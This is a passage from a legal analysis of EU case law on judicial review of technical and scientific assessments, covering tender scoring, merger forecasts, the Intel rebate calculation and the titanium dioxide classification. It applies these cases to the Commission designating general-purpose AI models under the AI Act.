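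The European Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General* (1986) proposed annulling the new refusal as well. The dispute centred on the computers' "word length", the amount of data they moved into and out of memory at a time. Most computers used words of 8, 16 or 32 bits, but the Cybers used 60-bit words, which let them do very large calculations quickly and precisely. The Commission had dismissed this feature as not specific to the Cybers. At the hearing it admitted a misunderstanding, but then argued that suitable software could largely achieve the same result on other machines. The Advocate General was not persuaded, and added that the Court could not be satisfied that the Commission would have reached the same conclusion without its mistake.

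The Advocate General thought that a correct view of the word length might also change the significance of other features, such as the computers' precision and architecture, so the Commission would have to redo its overall assessment. This reasoning would suit a challenge to a designation based on the many criteria of Annex XIII. For example, if the Commission misunderstood how an AI model uses external tools, the provider could argue that the mistake distorted the reading of every benchmark in which the model used them.

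The opinion also helps the Commission, because the Advocate General found it reasonable that the Commission had used the manufacturer's own documentation to choose which features to examine. A provider that advertises its model as equal to the best on the market will have trouble objecting if the Commission starts from those claims.

### Scoring the bids for Leonardo

The General Court's 2022 judgment in *Lenovo Global Technology Belgium BV v European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* concerned technology much closer to AI. EuroHPC is the EU body that develops Europe's supercomputing infrastructure. It wanted a supercomputer called Leonardo for Cineca, a research consortium in Italy, at an estimated cost of €120 million. Three bidders reached the final stage, and an expert committee scored them. In September 2020 EuroHPC awarded the contract to a company identified in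 the judgment only as "A".

| Criterion | Maximum | A | B | Lenovo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical value of the design | 40 | 38.38 | 33.89 | 35.65 |
| Cost performance | 45 | 44.50 | 45.00 | 36.09 |
| Quality of services | 20 | 19.50 | 17.50 | 19.00 |
| EU added value | 15 | 14.00 | 10.50 | 10.00 |
| Total | 120 | 116.38 | 106.89 | 100.74 |

Lenovo scored lower than A, and more than half of the gap came from cost performance. That criterion combined a performance score, an efficiency score and a mark for the quality of the bidder's benchmark analysis. The performance score came from two standard benchmarks. HPL, which measures calculating speed, counted for 60 percent, and HPCG, which tests how well processors communicate with memory, counted for 40 percent. Both give results in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second.

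Lenovo found a real error. The committee had used a minimum HPCG value of 2,500 teraflops when the correct figure was 2,700, and EuroHPC admitted it. The General Court then traced the effect of the error through the scores (paragraphs 67 to 74). The scale seems to have run from zero at the minimum to one for the best bid, a reading that reproduces the court's figures. Lenovo had the best HPCG result, 4,429, and A had 4,278. With the wrong minimum, A's score was:

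(4,278 − 2,500) ÷ (4,429 − 2,500) = 0.922

With the right one, it was:

(4,278 − 2,700) ÷ (4,429 − 2,700) = 0.913

B's result was closer to the minimum, so its score fell further, from 0.335 to 0.259. On the cost-performance criterion as a whole, the correction raised Lenovo from 36.09 points to 36.71 and A from 44.5 to 45, and lowered B from 45 to 44.84. A would have overtaken B on that criterion, but Lenovo would still have finished last, more than 15 points behind A overall. The General Court concluded that the error had not affected the committee's assessment and rejected the complaint.

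Lenovo had also alleged that A used a compression technique that made it impossible to measure the system's actual capabilities. The General Court discussed only the wrong minimum when it rejected the complaint, so the judgment gives little guidance on allegedly inflated benchmark results.

Lenovo's other technical arguments were less successful. It claimed that A's benchmark results could not be right, given the graphics processors in A's system. But Lenovo had not seen A's bid and relied mainly on a press release from a chip supplier. EuroHPC replied that A's design did not use the supplier's architecture in the way Lenovo assumed, and kept the details confidential. The General Court called the complaint "mere speculation" (paragraph 75) and saw no need to order EuroHPC to produce the bid.

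Lenovo also thought it impossible for A's system to use so much less electricity than its own when both contained the same processor. The judges answered that efficiency can also depend on graphics processors, memory, compiler settings, the software environment and the experience of the technical staff (paragraphs 84 to 87).

On "EU added value", the General Court split its review much as it later did in *Fincantieri*. It checked for itself whether the criterion was lawful, including whether it was linked to the contract and whether EuroHPC had announced it in advance. For the marks, it asked only whether Lenovo had shown them to be implausible. Lenovo had not, because the committee could point to concrete differences between the bids. For example, A offered the equivalent of 7.75 full-time staff for collaboration and Lenovo offered 2.

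The court dismissed the action in its entirety in October 2022 and ordered Lenovo to pay EuroHPC's costs.

One part of the judgment is hard to reconcile with the Munich case. Lenovo argued that EuroHPC should have asked A to clarify figures that Lenovo found suspicious. The General Court recalled the duty of careful examination (paragraph 66) but held that EuroHPC had not breached the principle of sound administration, since Lenovo had shown no manifest error and nothing in A's bid gave cause for doubt (paragraphs 82 and 88). If the duty depended on a manifest error, it would add almost nothing to the implausibility test. In the Munich case, the Court of Justice found a breach although nobody had proved the comparison wrong.

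The two judgments are easier to reconcile on their facts. The Munich university could show that the people who compared the microscopes did not know the relevant science, whereas Lenovo had only a suspicion about a document it had not read. A provider that doubts the Commission's tests would do well to send specific objections before the decision, so that the Commission can examine them and the court can check whether it did.

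The cases also show what counts as adequate reasons. The Munich university got recycled text. Lenovo received four files within a week of asking, including A's evaluation report, a detailed analysis of its own bid and a breakdown of both systems' costs. The General Court held that EuroHPC did not also have to provide a detailed comparative analysis of the two bids (paragraph 162). A provider facing designation might reasonably ask for more than a losing bidder gets, because the decision rests entirely on the comparison with other models.

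### Comparing models instead of machines

The Munich case is the better legal parallel. A university that met the conditions was entitled to the exemption, so the Commission had to make a technical appraisal and no policy choice, much as it would when comparing AI models. EuroHPC was a public buyer with broad freedom to choose and weigh its criteria, so courts may defer less to the Commission on a designation than the defeats of Lenovo and Fincantieri suggest.

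Comparing microscopes was easier than comparing AI models would be, because the buyer had said what the instrument was for. The stated research determined which features counted, so officials could ignore a difference of 80 kilovolts if the work did not need it. A general-purpose model has no stated use to determine which capabilities count, and the AI Act's definition does not provide one. The Commission would have to choose the tasks for the comparison and, to satisfy the Munich judgment, explain its choice.

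That judgment also affects who should make the comparison. The AI Office has technical staff and can turn to the scientific panel, so it is far less dependent than the Commission was in 1983. But the Court asked about knowledge of the fields in which the machine would be used. If a finding relied on a model's performance in virology, the provider could ask whether anyone on the Commission's side understood virology, as opposed to machine learning.

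It can also be unclear exactly what the Commission is measuring. Even in the microscope era, an instrument's capabilities could depend on its accessories. In the Stuttgart case on which Darmon gave his opinion, the Commission and the Belgian government argued that a Philips spectrometer, an instrument for identifying chemical elements, could detect potassium with the help of an accessory. Darmon saw no reason to doubt this. Far more factors can change an AI model's score, such as the wording of the instructions, the tools it may use, the number of attempts and the computing power it may spend on each answer. If a provider tested its model without tools and reported 60 percent on a programming benchmark, and the AI Office added tools and got 80, both figures could be accurate.

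In the Leonardo judgment, the General Court accepted that a supercomputer's performance can change considerably, citing Selene, an American machine that improved "very significantly" between June and November 2020. The court counted this against Lenovo, whose extrapolations from a supplier's press release could be wrong from the outset or out of date within months (paragraphs 78 and 79). A court might apply the same reasoning against a Commission decision that relied on old scores or on results for a different version of the model, and equally against a provider that offered one low score, obtained under its own conditions, as proof of what its model cannot do.

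The incentives are also reversed. Companies bidding for Leonardo wanted high scores, but their bids were binding, so the winner would have to deliver what it had promised. A provider that wants to avoid the systemic-risk class benefits from a low score and will never have to deliver the performance it reports. EuroHPC could accept A's figures without further inquiry because nothing in the bid looked doubtful. It would be risky for the Commission to do the same with a provider's figures, and a court would probably understand if the Commission insisted on running its own tests.

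Finally, small errors matter more near a legal boundary than in a contest with a clear loser. The wrong HPCG minimum changed A's score by only 0.009, which was harmless because Lenovo was far behind. But if the law had put every system scoring at least 0.92 in a regulated class, A would have been included at 0.922 but not at 0.913. The AI Act has no such line, but the Commission will need some working idea of how close is close enough, and a provider just inside that limit would have good reason to check the arithmetic.

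The Commission could reduce that risk by basing its finding on more than one comparison. In the Stuttgart case it had named three European spectrometers, and Darmon reasoned that even if one was unsuitable, the other two were enough to justify the refusal. A finding that a model matches several leading models on several benchmarks would be similarly hard to overturn by discrediting one result, if the Commission made clear that each comparison supported the conclusion on its own.

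## Forecasts, technical disputes and calculations in competition cases

The microscope decisions contained a few lines of reasons, and the experts in the Leonardo case worked from a scoring sheet. In competition cases the Commission writes decisions hundreds of pages long, full of forecasts and calculations, and companies hire economists and engineers to take them apart. The judges therefore have to go much further into the evidence. Tetra Laval and Intel both won on it. Microsoft, which brought plenty of experts of its own, lost. (The General Court had the name Court of First Instance until 2009, so the older cases use that name.)

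### Tetra Laval and the milk forecast

Tetra Laval, the group behind Tetra Pak cartons, bought Sidel, a French maker of machines that blow PET, a clear plastic, into bottles, in 2001. The two companies competed very little, so the Commission's main objection rested on a prediction. It expected drinks such as milk and juice to move from cartons to plastic bottles. It thought Tetra would then use its dominant position in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines, for instance with bundled offers or very low prices, until Sidel dominated its market too. The Commission prohibited the merger in October 2001 and, three months later, ordered Tetra to sell Sidel.

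The Court of First Instance annulled the prohibition in October 2002. The Commission then reopened its examination and cleared the deal in January 2003, subject to a commitment and obligations (European Commission, 2004). It still appealed, because it thought the judges had gone too far into the merits. Advocate General Tizzano agreed that the judges had made errors of law, particularly on the scope of judicial review, but thought their judgments should stand (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Opinion of the Advocate General in appeal Cases C-12/03 P*, 2004). The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in February 2005 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgments of the Court of Justice in Cases C-12/03 P*, 2005).

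The Commission had asked for more deference and instead got the test that companies have quoted against it ever since. At paragraph 39 the Court accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion in economic matters, but held that judges must still review how it interprets economic information. They have to check:

- whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent"
- whether it contains all the information needed to assess a complex situation
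- whether it can support the conclusions the Commission drew from it

Under the second and third points, the Commission can lose even when every fact it cites is true and comes from a respectable study, if it left out something important or if the studies do not support its conclusions.

For example, the Commission's theory depended on strong growth in plastic bottles for products that usually came in cartons, and the Commission had forecast such growth for long-life milk. At the hearing it admitted that this forecast was exaggerated. Only one of the three independent reports it had cited contained information on plastic packaging for milk, and the growth predicted there was small. The Commission had not explained why its own forecast differed from the others. The Court of Justice held that the lower court had carried out its review properly when it found evidence of this kind insufficient,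 incomplete and inconsistent.

Both courts also thought that, when the Commission predicted what Tetra would do, it should have considered Tetra's promise not to combine its carton offers with offers of Sidel's machines. The Court of Justice was more lenient about deterrence, and did not require the Commission to estimate, for every merger, how far the fear of detection and fines would keep the company from breaking the law.

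The Court considers that forecasts need particularly careful review when the chains of cause and effect are "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish" (paragraph 44). A finding that a finished model has frontier capability requires much less prediction, because the model can be tested. The closer parallel is a provider that notifies its model before training and argues that it will not match the leading models, because the Commission would have to rely on a forecast to reject that argument. The provider could then challenge the evidence as the milk producers' suppliers did, by asking which of the cited studies covers this kind of model and whether the Commission has described that study's predictions accurately.

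### How sure the Commission has to be

*Tetra Laval* did not settle how much doubt is acceptable when the evidence is good. The Court of Justice addressed that question in *CK Telecoms*, a case about two British mobile operators. In May 2016, the Commission had blocked Three's purchase of O2 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court must rule once more on the lawfulness*, 2023). The General Court annulled that decision in 2020 and required the Commission to show with a "strong probability" that the merger would significantly impede competition.

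The Court of Justice held that the General Court had required too much proof of harm to competition, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU Court of Justice's CK Telecoms judgment* (2023). The Commission needs to show only that such harm is "more likely than not". *Highest EU Court Reinforces Merger Control in Telco Sector and Beyond* (Bavasso, Buckland and Tagliavini, 2023) reports that the Commission succeeded at least partly on all six of its grounds of appeal. The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's whole judgment and sent the case back.

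The lower standard of proof did not weaken the test for evidence. Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), a post on a competition law blog, reads the ruling as leaving Tetra Laval intact. It also notes how often the Court of Justice found that the General Court had "distorted" the Commission's analysis. Judges who review a decision closely can also misread it, and an appeal against their judgment can succeed if they rejected an argument that the Commission never made.

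"More likely than not" is still a serious demand when a forecast has several steps. Suppose it has three, each independent of the others and each 80 percent likely. The chance that all three come true is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

That is barely more than half. At 75 percent per step it drops to 0.42, although each step still looks quite probable. Judges do not multiply probabilities like this, but the arithmetic shows why a long chain of predictions needs strong evidence at every step.

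It is uncertain whether the same standard applies to a designation. It would be a natural default, and it is far lower than the "for certain" standard in the Munich microscope case. But in merger control, the Commission must either approve or block each notified merger, so a higher standard for blocking would favour approval. The AI Act imposes no comparable duty to decide about every AI model, which gives a provider some room to argue for a stricter standard.

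### Microsoft and the degree of interoperability

In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its dominant position in operating systems for personal computers. Part of the case concerned work group servers, which store shared files, run printers and manage user accounts in an office. Companies such as Sun Microsystems sold operating systems for these servers and wanted technical information to make their products work better with Windows. Microsoft had refused to supply it.

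Rival servers could already work with Windows to some extent. Arnold & Porter's *Microsoft* (2007) describes the information as a means to improve interoperability rather than to establish it. The dispute was therefore about the degree of interoperability required. The Commission considered that rivals had to be able to work within a Windows network on an equal footing with Microsoft's own servers. Microsoft replied that this went much too far, and that rivals would need so much information that they could practically clone its product.

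The Court of First Instance (2007) heard the case in its Grand Chamber, which it reserved for very important disputes. It began with the standard formula of limited review, which it had until then applied in competition cases mainly to complex economic appraisals. The headnote of *Judgment of the Court* shows that the judges then used the word "Likewise" to extend the formula to decisions that result from "complex technical appraisals". They cited a case about medicines in support. The Commission would probably quote this passage first if a provider challenged its reading of benchmark results.

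A provider would quote the next paragraph, where the judges added that they must still review how the Commission interprets technical data, and applied the Tetra Laval test to that interpretation. The judgment therefore extended both limited review and the test for evidence from economic to technical assessments.

The judges then examined in detail how Microsoft's directory servers, which keep track of the users and computers on a network, exchanged information. Microsoft argued that these servers formed a "blue bubble", so tightly linked that a rival's server could join only by copying their inner workings. The judges distinguished the rules for communicating from the code that carries them out. Two companies can write different programs that follow the same rules, and the Commission had asked Microsoft to disclose the rules, not its source code. On that view, rivals could join the network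 without copying Windows.

Competition Policy International notes that the court emphasised the Commission's broad discretion and then also examined its market evidence in some detail, including surveys of IT executives. The surveys apparently showed that buyers of server software cared a great deal about full interoperability with Microsoft's products.

Microsoft also argued that rivals could manage with open standards, reverse engineering and additional software on users' computers. These methods gave rivals some interoperability, but the Commission had found that rivals needed more, and Microsoft had not shown that this finding was a manifest error. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case reports that the judges considered the required degree of interoperability well founded. WilmerHale's *Nothing New under the Sun* calls the judgment "very thorough and fact-oriented"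 and notes that the court found no manifest error in the Commission's decision.

Even if Microsoft had been right about everything its alternatives achieved, it could still have lost, because the Commission had set the level of interoperability they had to reach. A provider arguing that its model is weaker in biology would have the same problem if the Commission had reasonably decided that a model can match the leaders without equalling them in biology. However, the Commission had more legal support in 2004. It could draw on the definition of interoperability in an EU directive on computer programs, whereas the AI Act does not define "match".

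### How the Intel test worked

The Intel case comes closest to a dispute over numbers. In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for trying to shut its rival AMD out of the market for x86 processors, the type used in most personal computers. Most of the decision concerned rebates that Intel gave to computer makers on condition that they bought all or almost all of their processors from it.

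The Commission considered such rebates unlawful by their nature. It nevertheless added a calculation, which takes up more than 500 numbered paragraphs of the decision, to show that the rebates could exclude even a rival as efficient as Intel. The calculation started from the fact that a computer maker could not do without Intel, so a rival could compete only for a limited part of the maker's purchases, which the Commission called the contestable share. If the maker bought that share from the rival, it could lose Intel's rebates on everything else, and the rival would have to make up the loss.

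The mathematics is simple. Let *p* be Intel's price before the conditional rebates, *R* the total rebates at risk, *V* the number of processors the maker buys and *s* the contestable share. The price that the rival can charge, known as the effective price, is:

effective price = *p* − *R* ÷ (*s* × *V*)

If this is lower than the cost *c* that Intel would avoid by not making the processor, an equally efficient rival would lose money on the sale. The share it needs to avoid a loss is therefore:

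required share = *R* ÷ (*V* × (*p* − *c*))

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the result is to the contestable share. A maker buys 1,000 processors at $100 each and would lose $3,000 in rebates if it bought some of them from a rival supplier. Each processor costs $60 to make. If the contestable share is 7.1 percent, the rival sells 71 processors and must cut its price by about $42 to make up for the lost rebates, which leaves it with $58 per processor and a loss. At 10.4 percent, it sells 104, cuts its price by about $29 and makes a profit of about $11 on each. The required share, at which the rival breaks even, is 7.5 percent in this example.

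### The 7.1 percent for Dell

The Commission used 7.1 percent as the contestable share for Dell. The figure came from a spreadsheet Dell prepared in January 2004, when it was considering a partial switch to AMD. The Commission compared this figure with the required share for 13 quarters between December 2002 and December 2005. The required share was higher in nine of them, so an equally efficient rival would have made a loss in those quarters.

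Intel had evidence of a larger contestable share. A Dell executive wrote in November 2005 that Dell's plans assumed it could move about 25 percent of its volume to AMD within six to twelve months. Another internal email, from March 2004, mentioned 25 percent within 90 days, but only as an aspiration. The Intel employee responsible for the Dell account declared under oath that he had expected 15 to 25 percent in the first year.

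In *Intel Corporation v European Commission* (2022), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the spreadsheet was more detailed than this evidence and had greater evidential value (paragraphs 217 and 218). It gave little weight to the Intel employee's declaration by itself. But the other documents supported the declaration, and together they suggested that the true share could have been well above 7.1 percent.

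Some of the damaging figures came from the Commission itself. In its decision, it calculated that Dell's actual purchases from AMD, which began in 2006, implied a first-year share of between 8.2 and 10.1 percent. It described this as only slightly higher than its own figure of 7.1 percent, which it kept. In court, it offered a new analysis of the executive's email that put the range at 5.6 to 10.4 percent, and argued that 7.1 percent was well within that range.

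It did, but so did figures that would have changed the result:

| Estimate of the contestable share | Where it came from | Quarters in which a rival would have made a loss, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | Dell's 2004 spreadsheet | 9 |
| 8.2% to 10.1% | Dell's purchases from AMD in 2006 and 2007 | Between 3 and 8 |
| 10.4% | Top of the Commission's range for the email | 3 |
| 12.5% to 17.5% | Intel's experts, from the same email | At most 3 |

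The first and third results come from the judgment, and the other two follow from figures in it. In the first quarter of Dell's 2005 tax year, for example, the required share was 7.9 percent. A rival would have made a loss in that quarter at 7.1 percent but not at 8.2 percent.

The General Court held that the Commission had not proved the 7.1 percent (paragraph 256), so it did not need to decide which estimate was right. In a case about an infringement that can lead to a fine, the company benefits from the presumption of innocence and from any doubt the judges have (paragraphs 161 and 162). This is much more favourable to a company than the implausibility test in *Fincantieri*, under which a second respectable estimate would not have been enough to overturn the Commission's finding. A designation is not itself a punishment, so the Commission would presumably argue that the *Fincantieri* test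 applies to it. If that test applies to designations and the presumption of innocence applies to fines, the same evidence about a model could be good enough to designate it but too weak to support a fine for failing to notify it.

The Commission's analysis of Dell had a second problem, which Intel could show from the Commission's own figures. In the first four quarters, the required share never exceeded 6.6 percent, so a rival could have covered its costs. The Commission still concluded that the rebates could exclude a rival throughout the three years. It suggested that the contestable share might have been lower at first, before customers got used to AMD, but never estimated how much lower. When asked at the hearing why it had used one figure for the entire period, it cited "technical reasons" (paragraph 269).

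The General Court also refused to let the Commission repair the calculation with new analyses, because judges may not replace the reasoning in a decision with different reasoning (paragraphs 236 and 253). The "reinforcing factors" in the decision did not help the Commission either. For example, the Commission had said that Intel might pass Dell's lost rebates on to Dell's competitors, but had never calculated the effect.

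### Lenovo, NEC and the missing data

The judges found an input to the Dell calculation unproven and an input to the Lenovo calculation wrong. The Commission had valued Intel's conditional benefits to Lenovo for 2007 at $180 million, including $20 million for a longer warranty and $24 million for the use of a distribution hub in China. Those figures were what the benefits were worth to Lenovo, but Intel said that the two cost it only about $3 million to provide, which brought the total down to $138 million.

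The test was supposed to use an imaginary rival as efficient as Intel, which should have been able to provide a warranty or a hub at Intel's cost. The Commission instead assumed that the rival was smaller and had no hub, so it tested a less efficient company (paragraph 439). The contestable part of Lenovo's purchases was between 0.9 and 1.1 million notebook processors. Spread over that number, $180 million comes to $164 to $200 per processor, and $138 million comes to $125 to $153. The judges did not adopt Intel's figure. They held that the Commission had to work out the rival's costs and had not done so in the decision.

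The Commission also extrapolated too far from its data. For the computer maker NEC, it analysed only the last quarter of 2002 and applied the result to three years, although payments to NEC's European subsidiary later ranged from $3.3 million to $15.2 million a quarter. For HP, the calculation did not cover the first eleven months of the period.

The Commission extrapolated furthest in the case of Media-Saturn, a German electronics retailer. Intel's payments to the retailer passed the normal test between 2002 and 2007, so the Commission also counted the rebates that computer makers would lose. It assumed that every maker supplying the retailer received the same rebates as NEC had in that one quarter, although NEC supplied only 4 percent of the retailer's computers. The Commission explained that it had no other data, but the General Court replied that a lack of evidence does not allow the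 Commission to base conclusions on assumed facts (paragraph 478). A provider could cite this remark if the Commission had judged its model by the results of a different model trained with similar computing power.

### Why the whole fine fell

The Commission believed that the rebates were unlawful by their nature, in which case errors in the calculation might not have mattered. The General Court accepted that view in 2014 and dismissed Intel's action, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017. It held that the Commission must examine whether a company's rebates could exclude rivals if the company produces evidence during the procedure that they could not. If the Commission has made a calculation for this purpose, the General Court must consider the company's arguments against it.

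When the case came back, the General Court found errors in the Commission's analysis of all four computer makers and the retailer. The Commission had also failed to examine properly how much of the market the rebates covered and how long they lasted. For market coverage, the Commission tried to rely on a figure of 14 percent from the 2014 judgment, but the judges could not use it because it did not appear in the Commission's own decision (paragraph 498). The General Court's press release, *The General Court annuls in part the Commission decision imposing a fine* (2022), calls the analysis "incomplete".

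The General Court upheld the finding that Intel had also acted unlawfully by paying computer makers to delay, cancel or restrict particular products with AMD processors ("naked restrictions"). But the Commission had set a single fine for both kinds of conduct. When the judges asked in 2012 how much each had contributed to the fine, the Commission answered only that they reinforced one another. The General Court therefore could not tell how much of the fine was for the naked restrictions, and annulled all of it (paragraphs 528 and 529).

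The Commission lost its appeal in the Intel case in October 2024, more than fifteen years after the original decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024) explains that the General Court did not have to look for error-free reasoning that might have justified the result if the Commission had not set it out coherently in its decision. According to Noerr's *No clarity on exclusivity rebates*, the Commission had adopted a new decision in September 2023 about the naked restrictions alone, and Intel challenged that decision too.

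### What Tetra Laval and Intel did differently

The legal standard does not explain why Microsoft lost and Intel won. Both were appealing against fines for abuse of a dominant position, so both had the benefit of the doubt, and the judges in Microsoft's case expressly applied the Tetra Laval test. Timing may explain part of the difference. Microsoft might have faced a stricter review after 2011, when the Court of Justice held, in cases about copper tube cartels, that the Commission's margin of discretion does not excuse judges from an in-depth review of the law and the facts.

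The applicants' choice of what to attack probably mattered more. Tetra Laval and Intel attacked particular inputs on which the result depended, and could rely largely on the Commission's own material: the reports it had cited on milk, its table of quarterly shares and its estimate of Dell's purchases. Microsoft mainly contested the Commission's appraisal of how much interoperability was enough, and better facts about Microsoft's alternatives could not show that the Commission had set the level implausibly high.

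The Commission's evidence was also more varied in the Microsoft case. Its finding rested on how the servers communicated, what buyers wanted and what the existing methods could not do, so it would have stood even if one survey had been weak. For Dell, the main calculation depended on one percentage, and the supporting arguments were too vague or covered too short a period to replace that figure.

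Leaving numbers out of a finding of frontier capability would be a poor way for the Commission to protect it from challenge. The Commission could be tempted to do so because a provider could not then redo its calculations, as Intel did, but it would still have to give the provider adequate reasons, as in the Munich case, and answer the provider's evidence, as in Intel's.

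## Scientific evidence in the cases on feed antibiotics and titanium dioxide

In the competition cases, companies mostly challenged figures that the Commission had calculated itself. In disputes about food and chemicals, a committee of scientists usually does the technical work, and the Commission or the Council decides what to do with its advice. An authority can lose such a case if it rejects good advice or accepts bad advice. Pfizer lost its case against the Council, which it accused of wrongly rejecting scientific advice about a feed antibiotic. Some twenty years later, pigment and paint companies argued that the Commission should not have accepted the scientific advice it received about titanium dioxide, and they won.

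### A ban that the committee did not support

For decades, European farmers mixed small doses of antibiotics into the feed of healthy animals to make them grow faster. One of these growth promoters, Pfizer's virginiamycin, belongs to the streptogramins, a family of antibiotics that doctors also use. The fear was that bacteria in pigs and chickens would become resistant to virginiamycin, reach people through meat or contact with the animals, and make related human medicines useless.

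Denmark banned virginiamycin as a feed additive in January 1998, and the Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for advice. According to Segnana (2002), *Precautionary principle new developments in the case law*, the committee replied in July 1998 that it sympathised with Denmark's concern but saw no immediate risk to public health there. It thought the Danish data did not justify the ban and that a full risk assessment was not yet possible. In December 1998 the Council nevertheless withdrew the EU authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics.

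Pfizer sued and asked for the ban to be suspended in the meantime, but a judge refused the request in 1999. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he thought that a rise in resistance in human medicine could not be ruled out, and that the consequences would be very serious because certain medicines would no longer work against certain bacteria. If an AI provider asked for a designation to be suspended while its case ran, a court would weigh the risks in a similar way. The provider might find it even harder than Pfizer did to show urgency, because testing and reporting duties harm a business less than a ban.

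The main judgment, the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), dismissed Pfizer's action against the Council.

### What a risk assessment has to contain

The court divided risk assessment into a political task and a scientific one. The authority decides how much risk society should accept. Experts assess the risk as thoroughly as the available science allows, and the authority must be able to rely on their competence and independence. Their assessment must give the authority enough reliable information to understand the scientific question before it decides. The court treated such an assessment as an important procedural guarantee, much as the Court of Justice had treated the duty of careful examination in the Munich microscope case.

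Under the precautionary principle, an authority may act against a risk to health while the science is still uncertain, without waiting for the harm to occur. The scientists therefore did not have to prove that virginiamycin was harming anyone. The principle applies only where there is uncertainty, so it would be useless if the authority needed conclusive evidence first.

But the court ruled out precautionary measures based on "mere conjecture", as Segnana notes. The data available at the time must adequately support the suspicion of a risk, even if they do not establish how likely or serious it is. A plausible account of how resistance could spread, backed by some laboratory and field evidence, can be enough, but a lack of proof that an additive is safe is not.

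This reasoning might not help the Commission much in defending a finding of frontier capability. *Pfizer* was about uncertain harm, whereas the AI Act itself attaches the risk to frontier capabilities, so the Commission does not need the precautionary principle to show that a frontier model is dangerous. It might want to use the principle to resolve doubts about whether a model matches the most advanced models, for example by treating it as a match because the test results are mixed and a mistake could have serious consequences. Article 51 does not clearly allow that. Even if a court accepted the argument, the Commission would still need data that supported a match.

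### Disagreeing with the experts

The committee's opinion did not bind the Council. The court reasoned that scientific legitimacy does not entitle scientists to exercise public authority, and that the Council was politically responsible for protecting public health. The Council could therefore reject the opinion, but an authority that departs from its experts must give specific reasons, and those reasons must be at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion.

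The judges upheld the ban because the Council had met this condition. It had used parts of the committee's analysis and explained why it rejected the conclusion. It also had reports from international and national bodies that were worried about the same practice. Some scientists supported Pfizer, but the judges declined to choose between the two scientific views. They asked whether the Council had enough evidence for its conclusion, and decided that it did.

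On the same day, the Court of First Instance decided *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which concerned bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. The Council had even less advice in this case, as it had acted without a specific opinion from the committee. The judges accepted this only as an exception, and only because other material gave adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.

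Both judgments are relevant to the AI Act's scientific panel. If the panel advised that a model was well behind the most advanced models and the Commission still designated it as their equal, the provider could ask for reasons as technical as the panel's. A single sentence citing the Commission's "overall assessment" would look inadequate if the panel had provided twenty pages of test results. *Alpharma* is less of a problem for the Commission, because the Act expressly lets it designate a model on its own initiative. The Commission would still be wise to show that people with the right expertise, from either the panel or the AI Office, had done the assessment.

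### The white pigment and the rat study

A decision that follows expert advice can also be wrong. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics, paper, cosmetics, medicines and toys. EU chemicals law sorts substances that may cause cancer into known, presumed and suspected human carcinogens. In May 2016 the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled.

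The proposal went to the Committee for Risk Assessment, a group of experts at the European Chemicals Agency. In September 2017, the committee agreed by consensus on the weaker category of suspected carcinogen. The Commission followed the committee and applied that category to titanium dioxide powder if at least 1 percent of it consisted of particles of 10 micrometres or less. It added a note explaining that the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to significantly impair the lungs' ability to clear particles (General Court, *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission*, 2022). Companies had until October 2021 to adapt their labels (Bergeson and Hutton, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*, 2025).

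The committee's conclusion relied heavily on the Heinrich study, in which rats that inhaled titanium dioxide developed lung tumours. The companies objected to the rats used and the dose, among other things, but the objection that decided the case was about how to interpret the tumours.

Lungs contain cells called macrophages, which swallow inhaled particles and carry them away. If too much dust arrives, the macrophages fill up and the lungs stop clearing themselves properly. This is lung overload. It can lead to chronic inflammation and then to tumours, and if the overload is excessive, the tumours may reveal little about how hazardous the substance is. The committee therefore had to check whether the overload in the Heinrich study was still acceptable. It used a method called the Morrow calculation, in which the important quantity is the volume that the particles take up in the lungs:

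volume = mass ÷ density

The committee used the standard density of single titanium dioxide particles. But the study used nano-sized particles, which tend to clump together. A clump has gaps inside it, so it is less dense than a single particle, and the same mass takes up more space.

The density assumed for the particles can decide whether a study passes or fails, even with the same rats, dose and number of tumours, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rat's lungs hold 4 milligrams of titanium dioxide, and scientists would reject a study if the particles filled more than 2 cubic millimetres. At the density of solid titanium dioxide, roughly 4 milligrams per cubic millimetre, the particles fill about 1 cubic millimetre and the study passes. If the clumps weigh only 1.6 milligrams per cubic millimetre, they fill 2.5 cubic millimetres and the study fails.

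### Annulment in the General Court

Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Slovenia, the European Parliament, the Council and the chemicals agency intervened on the Commission's side in one or more of the actions in the case, and industry associations supported the companies.

In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) summarises the reasoning. The committee had left out the characteristics of the particles tested, their tendency to clump, and the lower density of the clumps, so its finding that the lung overload was acceptable was "implausible". By relying on the committee's opinion, the Commission had made the same manifest error of assessment.

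In the titanium dioxide case, the judges reviewed the committee's work as if it were the Commission's own, even though the Commission had not done the density calculation and might not have noticed the problem. A designation based on an alert from the scientific panel would probably be open to challenge over the panel's errors too.

The General Court gave a second reason. The law allows this classification only for a substance that has the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, which the judges understood as a property the substance has in itself. Titanium dioxide was a hazard only in a certain form, size and quantity, and only when the lungs were overloaded. The committee itself had called the hazard "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

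### Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion

France and the Commission appealed, and in February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta proposed setting the judgment aside. Ćapeta wrote that, in cases of scientific uncertainty, chemicals law makes the Commission the "final interpreter" of scientific data (paragraph 84), and that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists" (paragraph 86; both quoted in Kila 2025, *Titanium Dioxide*).

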